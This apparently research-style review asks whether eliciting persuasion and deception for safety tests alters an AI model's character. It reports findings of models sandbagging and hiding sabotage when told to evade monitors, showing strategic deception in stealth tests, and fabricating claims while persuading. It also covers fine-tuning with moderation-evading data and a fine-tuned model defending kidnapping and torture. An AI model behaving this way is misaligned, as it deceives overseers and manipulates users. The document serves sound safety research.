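# Does eliciting persuasion and deception for safety evaluations change an AI model's character?

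## What evaluators elicit, and what could change in the model

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from examples. Before a company releases one, its staff and sometimes outside testers run safety evaluations to estimate how much harm the model could do or help someone else do. Many of these evaluations concern weapons or hacking. Others test whether the model can influence people, for instance by talking someone out of a belief or misleading its supervisors without being noticed.

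To find out how persuasive or deceptive a model can be, evaluators tell it to argue as hard as it can, give it a secret goal, or train a copy of it until it is good at the task. This is called elicitation, which means any method of bringing out the most a model can do. Researchers have a concrete reason to ask whether elicitation changes a model's character, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes produces bad behaviour of many kinds, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The answer may depend on whether "the model" means the released system or a copy in a laboratory.

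### Why a test needs the model's best effort

Released chatbots decline many harmful requests, which protects the public but makes their abilities harder to measure. A model may score low because it can't do the task or because it won't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives an example from biology. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning line. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the line. That figure is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried to answer them fully.

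*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the public could encounter a model that doesn't refuse. Users find jailbreaks, prompts built to get past refusals, and new ones keep appearing as developers block the old. Some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own data, and researchers have repeatedly slipped harmful data past the moderation on such services. Anyone who steals the model's files, or downloads them if the developer has published them, gets everything the safeguards were holding back.

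Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to report results both with and without safeguards, because both are relevant to deciding how to release a model. A model that has a dangerous skill but firmly refuses to use it may be acceptable in a monitored chat service but clearly unsafe as a download.

Google DeepMind concedes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that other people may work much harder to elicit a capability than it does when assessing the risk, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative. OpenAI likewise calls its own results a lower bound that more prompting or further training could exceed. A developer's next round of ordinary training could also bring out a skill that an earlier test missed.

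Evaluators usually get around refusals with a helpful-only model, a variant trained to follow requests without refusing harmful ones and used for testing inside AI laboratories. Developers often train refusal together with everything else, so there may be no earlier version without refusals, and as Bowen and colleagues note, someone then has to build one. OpenAI built one for its most demanding biology tests, and its scores were close to Astra's. The helpful-only model scored 0.35 against Astra's 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein, and 0.45 against 0.42 on predicting which cells a coronavirus can enter. Refusals were probably not what limited Astra on those tasks.

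Removing a model's reluctance to persuade does not give it practice at persuading. An evaluator who wants to measure the upper limit of a model's persuasive skill may therefore have to train it to persuade, which is more invasive than training it to stop refusing.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do when it is made to try. A disposition is what it tends to do without being asked, across many situations. "Character" here means all of a model's dispositions taken together.

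A model's capability for deception can diverge widely from its inclination to misbehave. On OpenAI's evidence, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at concealment when told to conceal, but less inclined to misbehave without instruction. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it showed a worrying ability to deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes to hide acts of sabotage. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which limits what good behaviour in a test can prove.

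A model can also be willing to do something it lacks the skill to do. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tools that supplied the skill for dangerous acts the models could not have carried out unaided. Each task could be done with either a safe tool or a harmful one, and the harmful one came with an explicit warning. The safe tool then returned errors, and the researchers added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of how readily a model chooses the harmful tool.

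On PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when the same tool had a bland one, although the description and warnings stayed the same. A disposition that varies this much with a tool's name is hard to summarise in a single number, which makes it harder to compare a model's character before and after elicitation. PropensityBench does not cover persuasion, but there is no obvious reason to expect persuasive dispositions to be steadier.

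A persuasion attempt is a reply that argues for a position to change someone's mind, whether or not it succeeds, while persuasive success is the measured change in the listener's belief. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested only attempts. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any persuasion request, without a jailbreak. These results show how willing each model was to attempt persuasion, but not which would be the most convincing.

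### What training alters, and what it leaves alone

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training and stored by the developer as files. A prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, can change the answer a great deal but doesn't change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights by training the model to imitate example answers, such as a few thousand persuasive conversations. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes them by having the model produce its own answers and training it toward those that score well, where the score might be how much a listener's opinion changed. Either method can change the full set of weights or put its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers store separately and can attach or remove.

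Suppose an evaluator uses one of these methods to get the strongest persuader possible. The work produces a short lineage:

production model → copy → trained copy → transcripts

The production model is the one that users have or will have. The evaluator copies its files, trains the copy, and has the trained copy talk to volunteers or simulated users. In this report, an "elicited variant" is a copy whose weights someone changed to bring out a skill for an evaluation. The transcripts are the record of what the variant wrote.

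Training a copy of the model changes the copy's weights but not the original's, however manipulative the copy becomes. If the evaluator uses only prompts, there is no trained copy, and the evaluation produces only transcripts.

The production model changes only if something from the evaluation reaches it. An engineer could attach the wrong adapter to the released system or ship the wrong weights. Transcripts full of skilled manipulation could end up in the next model's training data. A team could also train the main model directly instead of a copy. Finally, the developer may respond to a high persuasion score by deciding to train the production model to be more careful, which is a change evaluators intend.

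With the lineage in view, the original worry divides into three questions:

1. Does the elicited variant behave differently elsewhere, on tasks that have nothing to do with the skill it learned?
2. Does the production model change?
3. Does anything persist once the test is over, such as stored weights, an adapter or transcripts?

Only experiments can show whether the variant changes, because that depends on how learning spreads inside a network. Whether the production model changes depends mostly on how a laboratory handles its files and data. A variant could become dishonest about everything without changing the released model. Even if the laboratory deleted that variant, its transcripts could remain on a shared drive and end up in a later training run.

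### The tests that developers and institutes run

One of the fullest public descriptions of a manipulation test is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company measured two things separately, one of which was propensity, or how often Gemini used manipulative tactics in conversation. To measure this, it had a chatbot play a user facing a decision. In one condition, it instructed Gemini simply to help the user decide. In the other, it instructed Gemini to win the user over to a given position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it was free to use.

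To measure efficacy, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a Gemini model given the adversarial instructions, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers recorded each person's opinion as a number before and after the conversation or flashcards, then checked whether the person would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even under the neutral instructions. Both models beat the flashcards on most measures, but the difference in efficacy between them was not statistically significant. A test of persuasive success alone would therefore have missed the change in disposition between generations. Google DeepMind (2026) measured disposition and capability separately in a later study, which randomly assigned participants to a group without AI or to one of two AI groups, where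 the model was directed either explicitly or non-explicitly. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, which it groups with weapons and cyber skills as a dual-use capability (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026).

Tests of deception divide the same way. Google DeepMind ran stealth challenges on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model receives a devious objective and has to reach it without raising suspicion. In one, it works as a customer-support agent who can close more tickets by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The model solved one of four stealth challenges, and three of eleven that test whether it can discover and use facts about its own situation. These are capability tests because the evaluators supply the objective.

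Outside testers looked at the model's disposition instead, and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not yet good enough at stealth. That seems a fair reading of the scores, but it depends on the model's lack of skill, so it gives no reason to think a later model with that skill would be safe.

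Academic groups run elicitation tests that rely more on role-play. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cast eight models as criminals in a text-based simulation with guards who react and 40 tasks, including thefts, kidnappings and prison breaks. The models showed more sophistication in deceiving people and coordinating accomplices than in technical attacks. Tang and colleagues state that the simulation does not test whether a model would form such intentions by itself. However, they also counted the runs in which a model used more force or did more damage than its task required, which measures a tendency rather than a skill. An elicited run can evidently give some information about a model's disposition, although its behavior when playing a kidnapper may be a poor guide to how it answers a customer.

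Government institutes have had less opportunity to do this kind of work. An early 2025 survey by Bowen and colleagues found that public bodies and independent evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions. For example, the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 assessment of four leading models reported on cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and on how effective the safeguards were.

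Google DeepMind's manipulation study and *VirtualCrime* use instructions to elicit the behavior they test. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither can lastingly alter its character. The question is harder to answer when evaluators decide that instructions are not enough.

### Persuasion and deception in current safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities the developer watches for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Whether the developer has a standing reason to build a strong persuader depends partly on this framework. The large developers have moved in different directions on persuasion.

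OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the first version's most severe threshold, which was content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), dropped the category and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

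Mowshowitz found the reasoning entirely unconvincing. He also cites an assessment, generated by OpenAI's own o3 model, that persuasion should be reinstated at least as a research category. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the new text no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Adler's point may matter more here, because someone misusing a model would use fine-tuning to get more out of it than prompts can. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. The GPT-6 Astra card from the following month still gives ratings for the same three categories and none for persuasion.

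By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September of that year, with version 3 of its framework. The current version, 3.1 of 17 April 2026, keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory and research on the risk nascent. It recommends only moderately strict security for such a model's weights, partly because it expects the harm to unfold slowly enough for society to respond.

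xAI, as its Grok card shows, includes harmful manipulation in its framework too. So does METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an independent evaluation group, which makes it one of four primary risk categories.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks both cover deception, under other names. OpenAI lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. A model reaches Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Version 3 of its framework used the same definition for a critical level. Version 3.1 makes it a "tracked" level, a lower tier with proportionate precautions, and requires periodic assessments of any model that reaches it,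 including assessments of risky uses inside the company.

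## Eliciting without training: prompts, answer selection and steering

An evaluator who wants a model to be more persuasive than it is by default has three options that don't change its weights. They can write a prompt that asks for persuasion, generate many candidate replies and send only the best, or steer the model, which means adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. None of these methods creates an elicited variant, but they can still change the model's behaviour during the test, sometimes in ways the evaluator didn't ask for.

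### How long the effect lasts

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. It affects the model only while it is in the context, which consists of the conversation so far and any instructions that came before it. In a new conversation without the prompt, the model has the same weights and input as if the test had never been run, so its behaviour can vary only through the usual randomness in its replies. This follows from how the software works, so no experiment is needed to show it.

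The argument covers the model by itself, but most people use a model through a product, and some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into later ones. An evaluator who ran a persuasion test through an ordinary account with that feature on might find traces of the test in later chats. Deleting the notes would end the effect, but a prompt's influence becomes much harder to undo if a developer later trains a model on the transcripts.

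A steering vector similarly affects only the replies generated while engineers add it, although the vector is a small file that someone can keep and reuse. (The next section covers the experiments that steer models on persuasion, along with those on training.) Answer selection also leaves the model unchanged, but it requires training a second model to select the answers.

### What persuasion prompts can do

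*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these methods. It consisted of three online experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, that tested 19 models on 707 political issues. 42,357 people in the UK took part, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

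Each participant rated a policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model for two to ten turns and rated the policy again. The control group talked about something nonpolitical, such as dogs or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every persuading model to win the user over to a given position, or to strengthen the user's existing support for it, without revealing this goal. Even the plainest version of the test therefore required some concealment. The researchers then added one of eight strategies at random, the simplest of which was only to be as persuasive as possible.

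With that simple prompt, models moved people by 8.34 points on average. A prompt that told the model to lead with facts, evidence and research findings moved them by 10.60 points, which is 27% more. The next best prompt beat the simple one by 1.37 points. Appealing to the user's moral values did worse than the simple prompt, and so did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out a person's views before arguing, though both strategies are well regarded in political psychology. An evaluator who had picked either of them would have underestimated how persuasive the models could be.

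The information prompt's advantage seems to come largely from the number of claims the model makes. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation across all the study's conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points.

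Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again a month after the first experiment and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. A persuasion test that uses only prompts can therefore have a lasting effect on participants' opinions, though it leaves the model unchanged. The researchers told people after the conversation that an AI had written the messages and had been designed to persuade. That is good practice, but the follow-up result suggests that it doesn't fully reset people's views.

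### Selecting the best of many replies

Answer selection exploits the fact that a model can give different answers to the same message, some more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, using 56,283 conversations from their first experiment for which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. They cut each conversation into partial versions (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the final change in opinion from each one. The copy also learned to predict the user's next message and their rating of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting.

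After each message from a participant, the speaking model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The speaking model received no feedback about which reply was chosen, so it learned nothing from the selection. Without the reward model, it would go back to sending its first reply.

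For two open models from Meta, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, the researchers could compare selection directly with supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each on 9,270 conversations in which people had moved further than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
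| Neither method | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Selection from 12 replies | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Fine-tuning and selection | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Averaged over both models, selection added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which was not statistically significant. With selection, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

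The study's best-known result is that "post-training" raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure is the increase from 5.93 to 8.97 points, which came from using a reward model to select answers, without changing the persuader's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues count selection as post-training because building the reward model took training. The result is therefore not evidence that training a model to persuade makes it 50% more persuasive.

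This is good news for an evaluator who wants to avoid altering the model's character, because selection, which leaves the model unchanged, was also the stronger method here. However, selection helped much less on commercial models, adding an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8 across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these models give more consistent answers, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. Selection can only pick from replies the model actually produces, so if a model almost never writes its most manipulative possible reply, 20 attempts probably won't include it.

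The method could be improved. The reward model compared only replies written under the same prompt, so it could not switch from storytelling to statistics when that would have suited the conversation better. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts would work better and regard their result as a lower bound. An evaluator could also generate far more than 20 candidates, though this would take more compute. It seems worth exhausting these options before training the speaker.

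Answer selection does leave behind a reward model, which is a copy of GPT-4o with its weights changed to recognise what persuades people. The reward model doesn't argue with anyone by itself, but it could make another model more persuasive by choosing among its answers, and a developer could use its scores as the reward in later reinforcement learning. Even though the evaluator never trained the model that wrote the answers, someone has to decide what happens to the reward model after the test.

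### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims that the models made. It scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

The information prompt, which increased persuasion the most, also lowered the share of accurate claims. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The prompt asked for new facts, specific studies and expert opinions, and a model that has to supply 25 of them may go beyond what it knows. Whatever the cause, these models became less truthful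 although the evaluator had not asked for falsehoods and their weights had not changed.

Selection reduced accuracy less. On the Llama models, it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points while increasing persuasion by 2.32 points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points. One likely reason is that many of the conversations the Llama models learned to imitate came from GPT-4o, whose claims were more accurate than theirs. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations can apparently make a model more accurate if the examples are more accurate than the model was.

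If falsehood were what made the models persuasive, an evaluator could hardly elicit persuasion without also eliciting falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-405B a prompt that cast it as an unscrupulous canvasser, free to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, while persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the study's conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

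The experiment with the canvasser prompt is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Llama made little use of its permission to lie freely. Its claims were still 73% accurate, so the test provides little evidence about what wholesale fabrication would do. But the comparison between commercial models supports the same conclusion. The information prompt reduced the accuracy of the August 2024 GPT-4o by about 5 points and that of Grok 3 by about 28, yet Grok 3's gain in persuasion was not reliably larger. Together, the results favour the view that falsehood accompanied persuasion but did not cause it. An evaluator could probably insist on accuracy without losing much of the measured skill, although nobody in this study tried a prompt that demanded both accuracy and persuasion.

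Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the combinations of model, prompt, selection and personalisation that should work best, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. These figures come from the accepted journal version. The July 2025 preprint reported 26.5 points and 29.7%, and the main results on prompts, selection and fine-tuning are identical in both.

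The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. This routine update to a production model therefore changed persuasiveness and accuracy more than answer selection did in any model in the study. Anyone worried about production models becoming more manipulative should probably watch ordinary updates at least as closely as safety tests.

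The study measured what the models said while they were persuading, but included no unrelated questions in the same conversations. It therefore can't show whether a model that has spent ten turns as a canvasser would then give worse medical advice.

### Can a prompt shift character within a conversation?

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in models they had fine-tuned or steered. In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that it can also arise without changing the weights. When they put examples of bad answers on one narrow subject into the context, the models gave misaligned answers on other subjects. They attribute this to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context. Instructing the models to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

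Prompts of this kind expose the model to harmful text and also invite it to continue in the same way, because they lay the text out as a series of questions and answers with the last answer left blank. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues separated the exposure from the invitation. They used sets of eight harmful answers that gave reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. They presented the same answers both as earlier replies for the model to continue from and, in a separate version, as document excerpts for it to consult.

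The researchers then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers presented the harmful answers as replies to continue than when they presented them as documents. The difference was 30.0 percentage points in the finance version and 31.6 in the sports version. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples for each subject.

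Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 35 that did not. The rates barely changed, at 28.6% against 1.1% for finance. In one case, a person isolated after moving abroad asked for help. After seeing the financial advice as its own earlier replies, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After reading the same advice as excerpts, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

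In further tests, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt both contained harmful content and invited the model to continue it. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples. Explicitly asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised misaligned answers from 0% to 68.0%, but the same request had no effect when the documents contained safe advice of matching length.

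The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed it too, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not. A group of smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, where refusals became more common.

Liu and colleagues concede that instruction-following would predict much of this. If someone asks a model to continue in a reckless style and it gives reckless advice about loneliness, it has arguably done what it was told, and "character" may be too strong a word. That explanation is less convincing for the version with no explicit request, where the examples simply ended in a blank for the model to continue from. Under either explanation, the model's answers to unrelated questions are a poor guide to its ordinary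 dispositions while such material is in the context, but they become a good guide again once it is removed.

None of these examples involved persuasion. The closest were false statements of fact, which produced a gap of 16.4 points on Gemini. A series of manipulative conversations would plausibly work like one of reckless financial tips, since both show an adviser who disregards the user's interests, but this is a guess.

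### Writing an evaluation prompt

The practical lesson is to ask for the skill without asking the model to be a certain kind of speaker. A prompt that says "argue for this position with the best evidence you can find" describes a task, whereas the canvasser prompt in the persuasion study describes a person. Liu and colleagues found that an explicit description of a bad character could produce broad misalignment without any examples. The plainer instruction may also elicit the skill better. In the persuasion study, the information prompt beat every strategy that was more psychological, and permission to lie added no measurable benefit.

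Evaluators sometimes need to show a model examples, such as transcripts of conversations that changed people's minds. They can label these as reference material in the system message, the developer's instructions that the model reads first. Liu and colleagues tried this with prompts that had produced misaligned answers between 40% and 56% of the time. When a system message marked the harmful block of the prompt as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each version were misaligned. The model could still use facts from the block, but whether it would also pick up persuasive technique is unknown. An evaluator who wants the highest possible score may find that examples to imitate work better than reference material, and in that case it makes sense to test both ways and report the difference.

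Long tests need particular care because a model's earlier replies are part of its context. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a history of harmful replies had little effect when the next message was neutral, with at most 4.8% of answers misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue in the same way raised the rate by roughly 45 percentage points on Gemini. A test script that follows a manipulative conversation with "now use the same approach on the next user" would combine a harmful history with an instruction to continue it. Starting each task in a fresh conversation avoids this.

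The source of the text can also matter. When the harmful answers came from a tool, such as a search function, Grok 4.1 mostly did not follow the instruction to continue them, and fewer than 2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same answers appeared as its own earlier replies, the rate was 35.2% for finance. Test software that merges everything into one block of text removes the distinction between sources, which some models rely on.

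The same caution applies to questions about the model's character. If an evaluator runs a persuasion test and then asks in the same conversation how the model would handle a lonely user or a chance to gain power, the answers may reflect the prompt more than the model. Asking in a fresh conversation measures the model's ordinary dispositions. Asking in both conversations, and again after a harmless conversation of similar length, would measure how far the prompt had shifted them. This takes a few dozen extra questions and would fill the gap left by the persuasion study.

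## Training for persuasion: what changes outside the task

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on persuasive conversations and found that this did little to make them more persuasive to real people. They did not look at what else the training had changed, but later experiments on small open models did. Some of these used reinforcement learning, which lets a model discover tactics that no example taught it. In the experiments that tested new topics or settings, the trained models kept some of the habits they had learned.

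### Measuring attempts that nobody asked for

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which measures how often a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. It has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. For each statement, GPT-4o plays a user whose starting belief in it is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, and the model under test is asked to persuade this user. A second instance of GPT-4o judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

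Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the evaluator's labels matched the majority label 84% of the time. But the evaluator did hardly better than chance at grading the strength of an attempt on a 100-step scale, so APE records only whether a reply attempts persuasion.

A high score on the original APE mostly reflects compliance, because the prompt tells the model to persuade. GPT-4o complied on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful statements, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o through the service OpenAI offers customers, using data designed to evade moderation. Its refusal rates across five kinds of harmful topic fell from 9–39% to 2% or less. A helpful-only variant would presumably score about the same, and that score would not show whether the model would try to persuade people without being asked.

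The results did affect one production model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers reported the worst cases to Google, after which a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. The improvement doesn't seem to have carried over to the next generation, since the same group found in 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any persuasion request.

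*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures disposition by removing the instruction to persuade from the prompt. The original prompt tells the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". The modified version, UnPromptedAPE, asks the model to consider a statement, gives a sceptical user's opinion of it, and requests "a response accordingly". The model can agree with the user, weigh both sides or argue for the statement. Because the statement is still in the prompt, the test can't show whether a model would raise such a subject by itself. But a model that argues for a conspiracy theory in this test does so without being told to, and to a user who has just rejected it.

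### Fine-tuning on truthful arguments about harmless subjects

Chang and colleagues used this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on arguments from a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers measured how persuasive language models were. The dataset has 1,294 arguments about 56 claims, which the Anthropic team chose to be nuanced but not polarising. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 arguments that deliberately use falsehoods, which the original study had included to test whether deception works. This left about a thousand arguments. In each training example, the claim is the user's message and the argument is the model's reply.

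For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on an "evil" dataset, which pairs prompts with stereotypically malicious replies. The table gives the percentage of first replies in which each model tried to persuade the user of the statement.

| Type of statement | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91 | 93 | 6 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 | 29 |
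| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 | 30 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 | 70 |
| Undermining control of AI | 25 | 33 | 59 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 4 | 82 |

Training on harmless persuasion more than doubled the rate at which the model argued for conspiracy theories, none of which it had seen in training. It also began to argue occasionally for plainly harmful acts. When a user objected to a statement that recommended kidnapping someone's relative and sending the family videos of torture, the original model agreed that this was wrong, but the fine-tuned model called the user's view "deeply troubling" and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

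Of these increases, only the one for conspiracy is clearly too large to be chance. Each category has 100 statements, and the whole-number percentages suggest one conversation per statement. On that basis, a rise from 0% to 4% or from 25% to 33% could easily be luck. Chang and colleagues ran no significance tests and trained each model only once. They also tested only one model of one size, on one persuasion dataset, and did not have people check the evaluator's verdicts on the new version of the test.

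UnPromptedAPE also counts only persuasion in favor of a statement. If a model argues passionately that a conspiracy theory is false, the evaluator records no attempt. This is reasonable for conspiracies and harmful acts, where arguing against the statement isn't a safety concern. On controversial issues, however, Chang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as taking a definite side, sometimes against the statement, where the original had given a balanced answer. The model may therefore have argued more in both directions even though the measured rate on these issues barely changed (78% before, 77% after).

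Much of the effect could come from the format of the training data. During training the model learned to produce an argument for a claim it was shown, and it does the same in the test, where the claim appears in its instructions. A model could do this without any new wish to change minds. Alternatively, fine-tuning on almost anything might have weakened the habit of giving balanced answers. A copy trained on the same amount of neutral explanation would help settle this, but the study didn't include one.

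### Why the "evil" model and the steered models help

The table shows that learning to persuade changed the model quite differently from learning to be malicious. The malicious ("evil") copy nearly stopped arguing for true statements and argued for 82% of the harmful ones, so it seemed to favour whatever was false or cruel. The persuasion copy argued for true statements as often as before and rarely for harmful ones. It looks like a more argumentative version of the original model, with somewhat worse judgement about which statements are worth arguing for.

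Chang and colleagues also tried to elicit unprompted persuasion by steering models instead of training them. They extracted vectors for three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) and applied them first at single layers and then at every layer. The steered models showed the traits, but they attempted persuasion about as often as before. The largest increase the researchers highlight was from 24% to 28%, on conspiracy theories with the vector for making things up, and the rate fell slightly in several other categories. None of the steered models argued for a harmful act.

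Chang and colleagues built a fourth vector from 36 pairs of APE replies, one in each pair an attempt to persuade and the other not. It should have had the best chance of working because it came from the benchmark they were testing on, but it did no better than the others. The experiment covers only a few steering strengths on a single 7-billion-parameter model, so steering could still work elsewhere. Steering appears to carry less risk of side effects than fine-tuning, but if it can't make a model attempt persuasion more often, it may not help evaluators bring out much persuasive skill either.

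### Does this kind of fine-tuning buy any skill?

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used the same Anthropic dataset in a study of human readers, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They had 835 Americans each read texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The texts came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at different stages of training, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Fine-tuning on the persuasion data increased attitude change by a modest 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage. Preference optimisation, a further stage that trains a model to favour the better of two arguments, added almost nothing (0.03).

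Supervised fine-tuning did better here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, but the two results are hard to compare because Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts instead of conversations. GPT-4's texts also did no better than the neutral text, which is odd given how well similar models do in conversation.

Dalmiere and colleagues used a training method that should worry anyone who wants to limit side effects. They started from a version of Llama already altered to refuse less, but it still refused the instruction to write more persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites before giving it any persuasion data. This worked, but the persuasive variant had also learned to imitate conspiracy theorists. If it later behaved badly on unrelated questions, nobody could say that persuasion training was the cause, and the conspiracy training would be the more obvious explanation.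 An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model wouldn't need the conspiracy stage.

### A prosecutor with a reward for convictions

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, and Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that fabricating information often worked.

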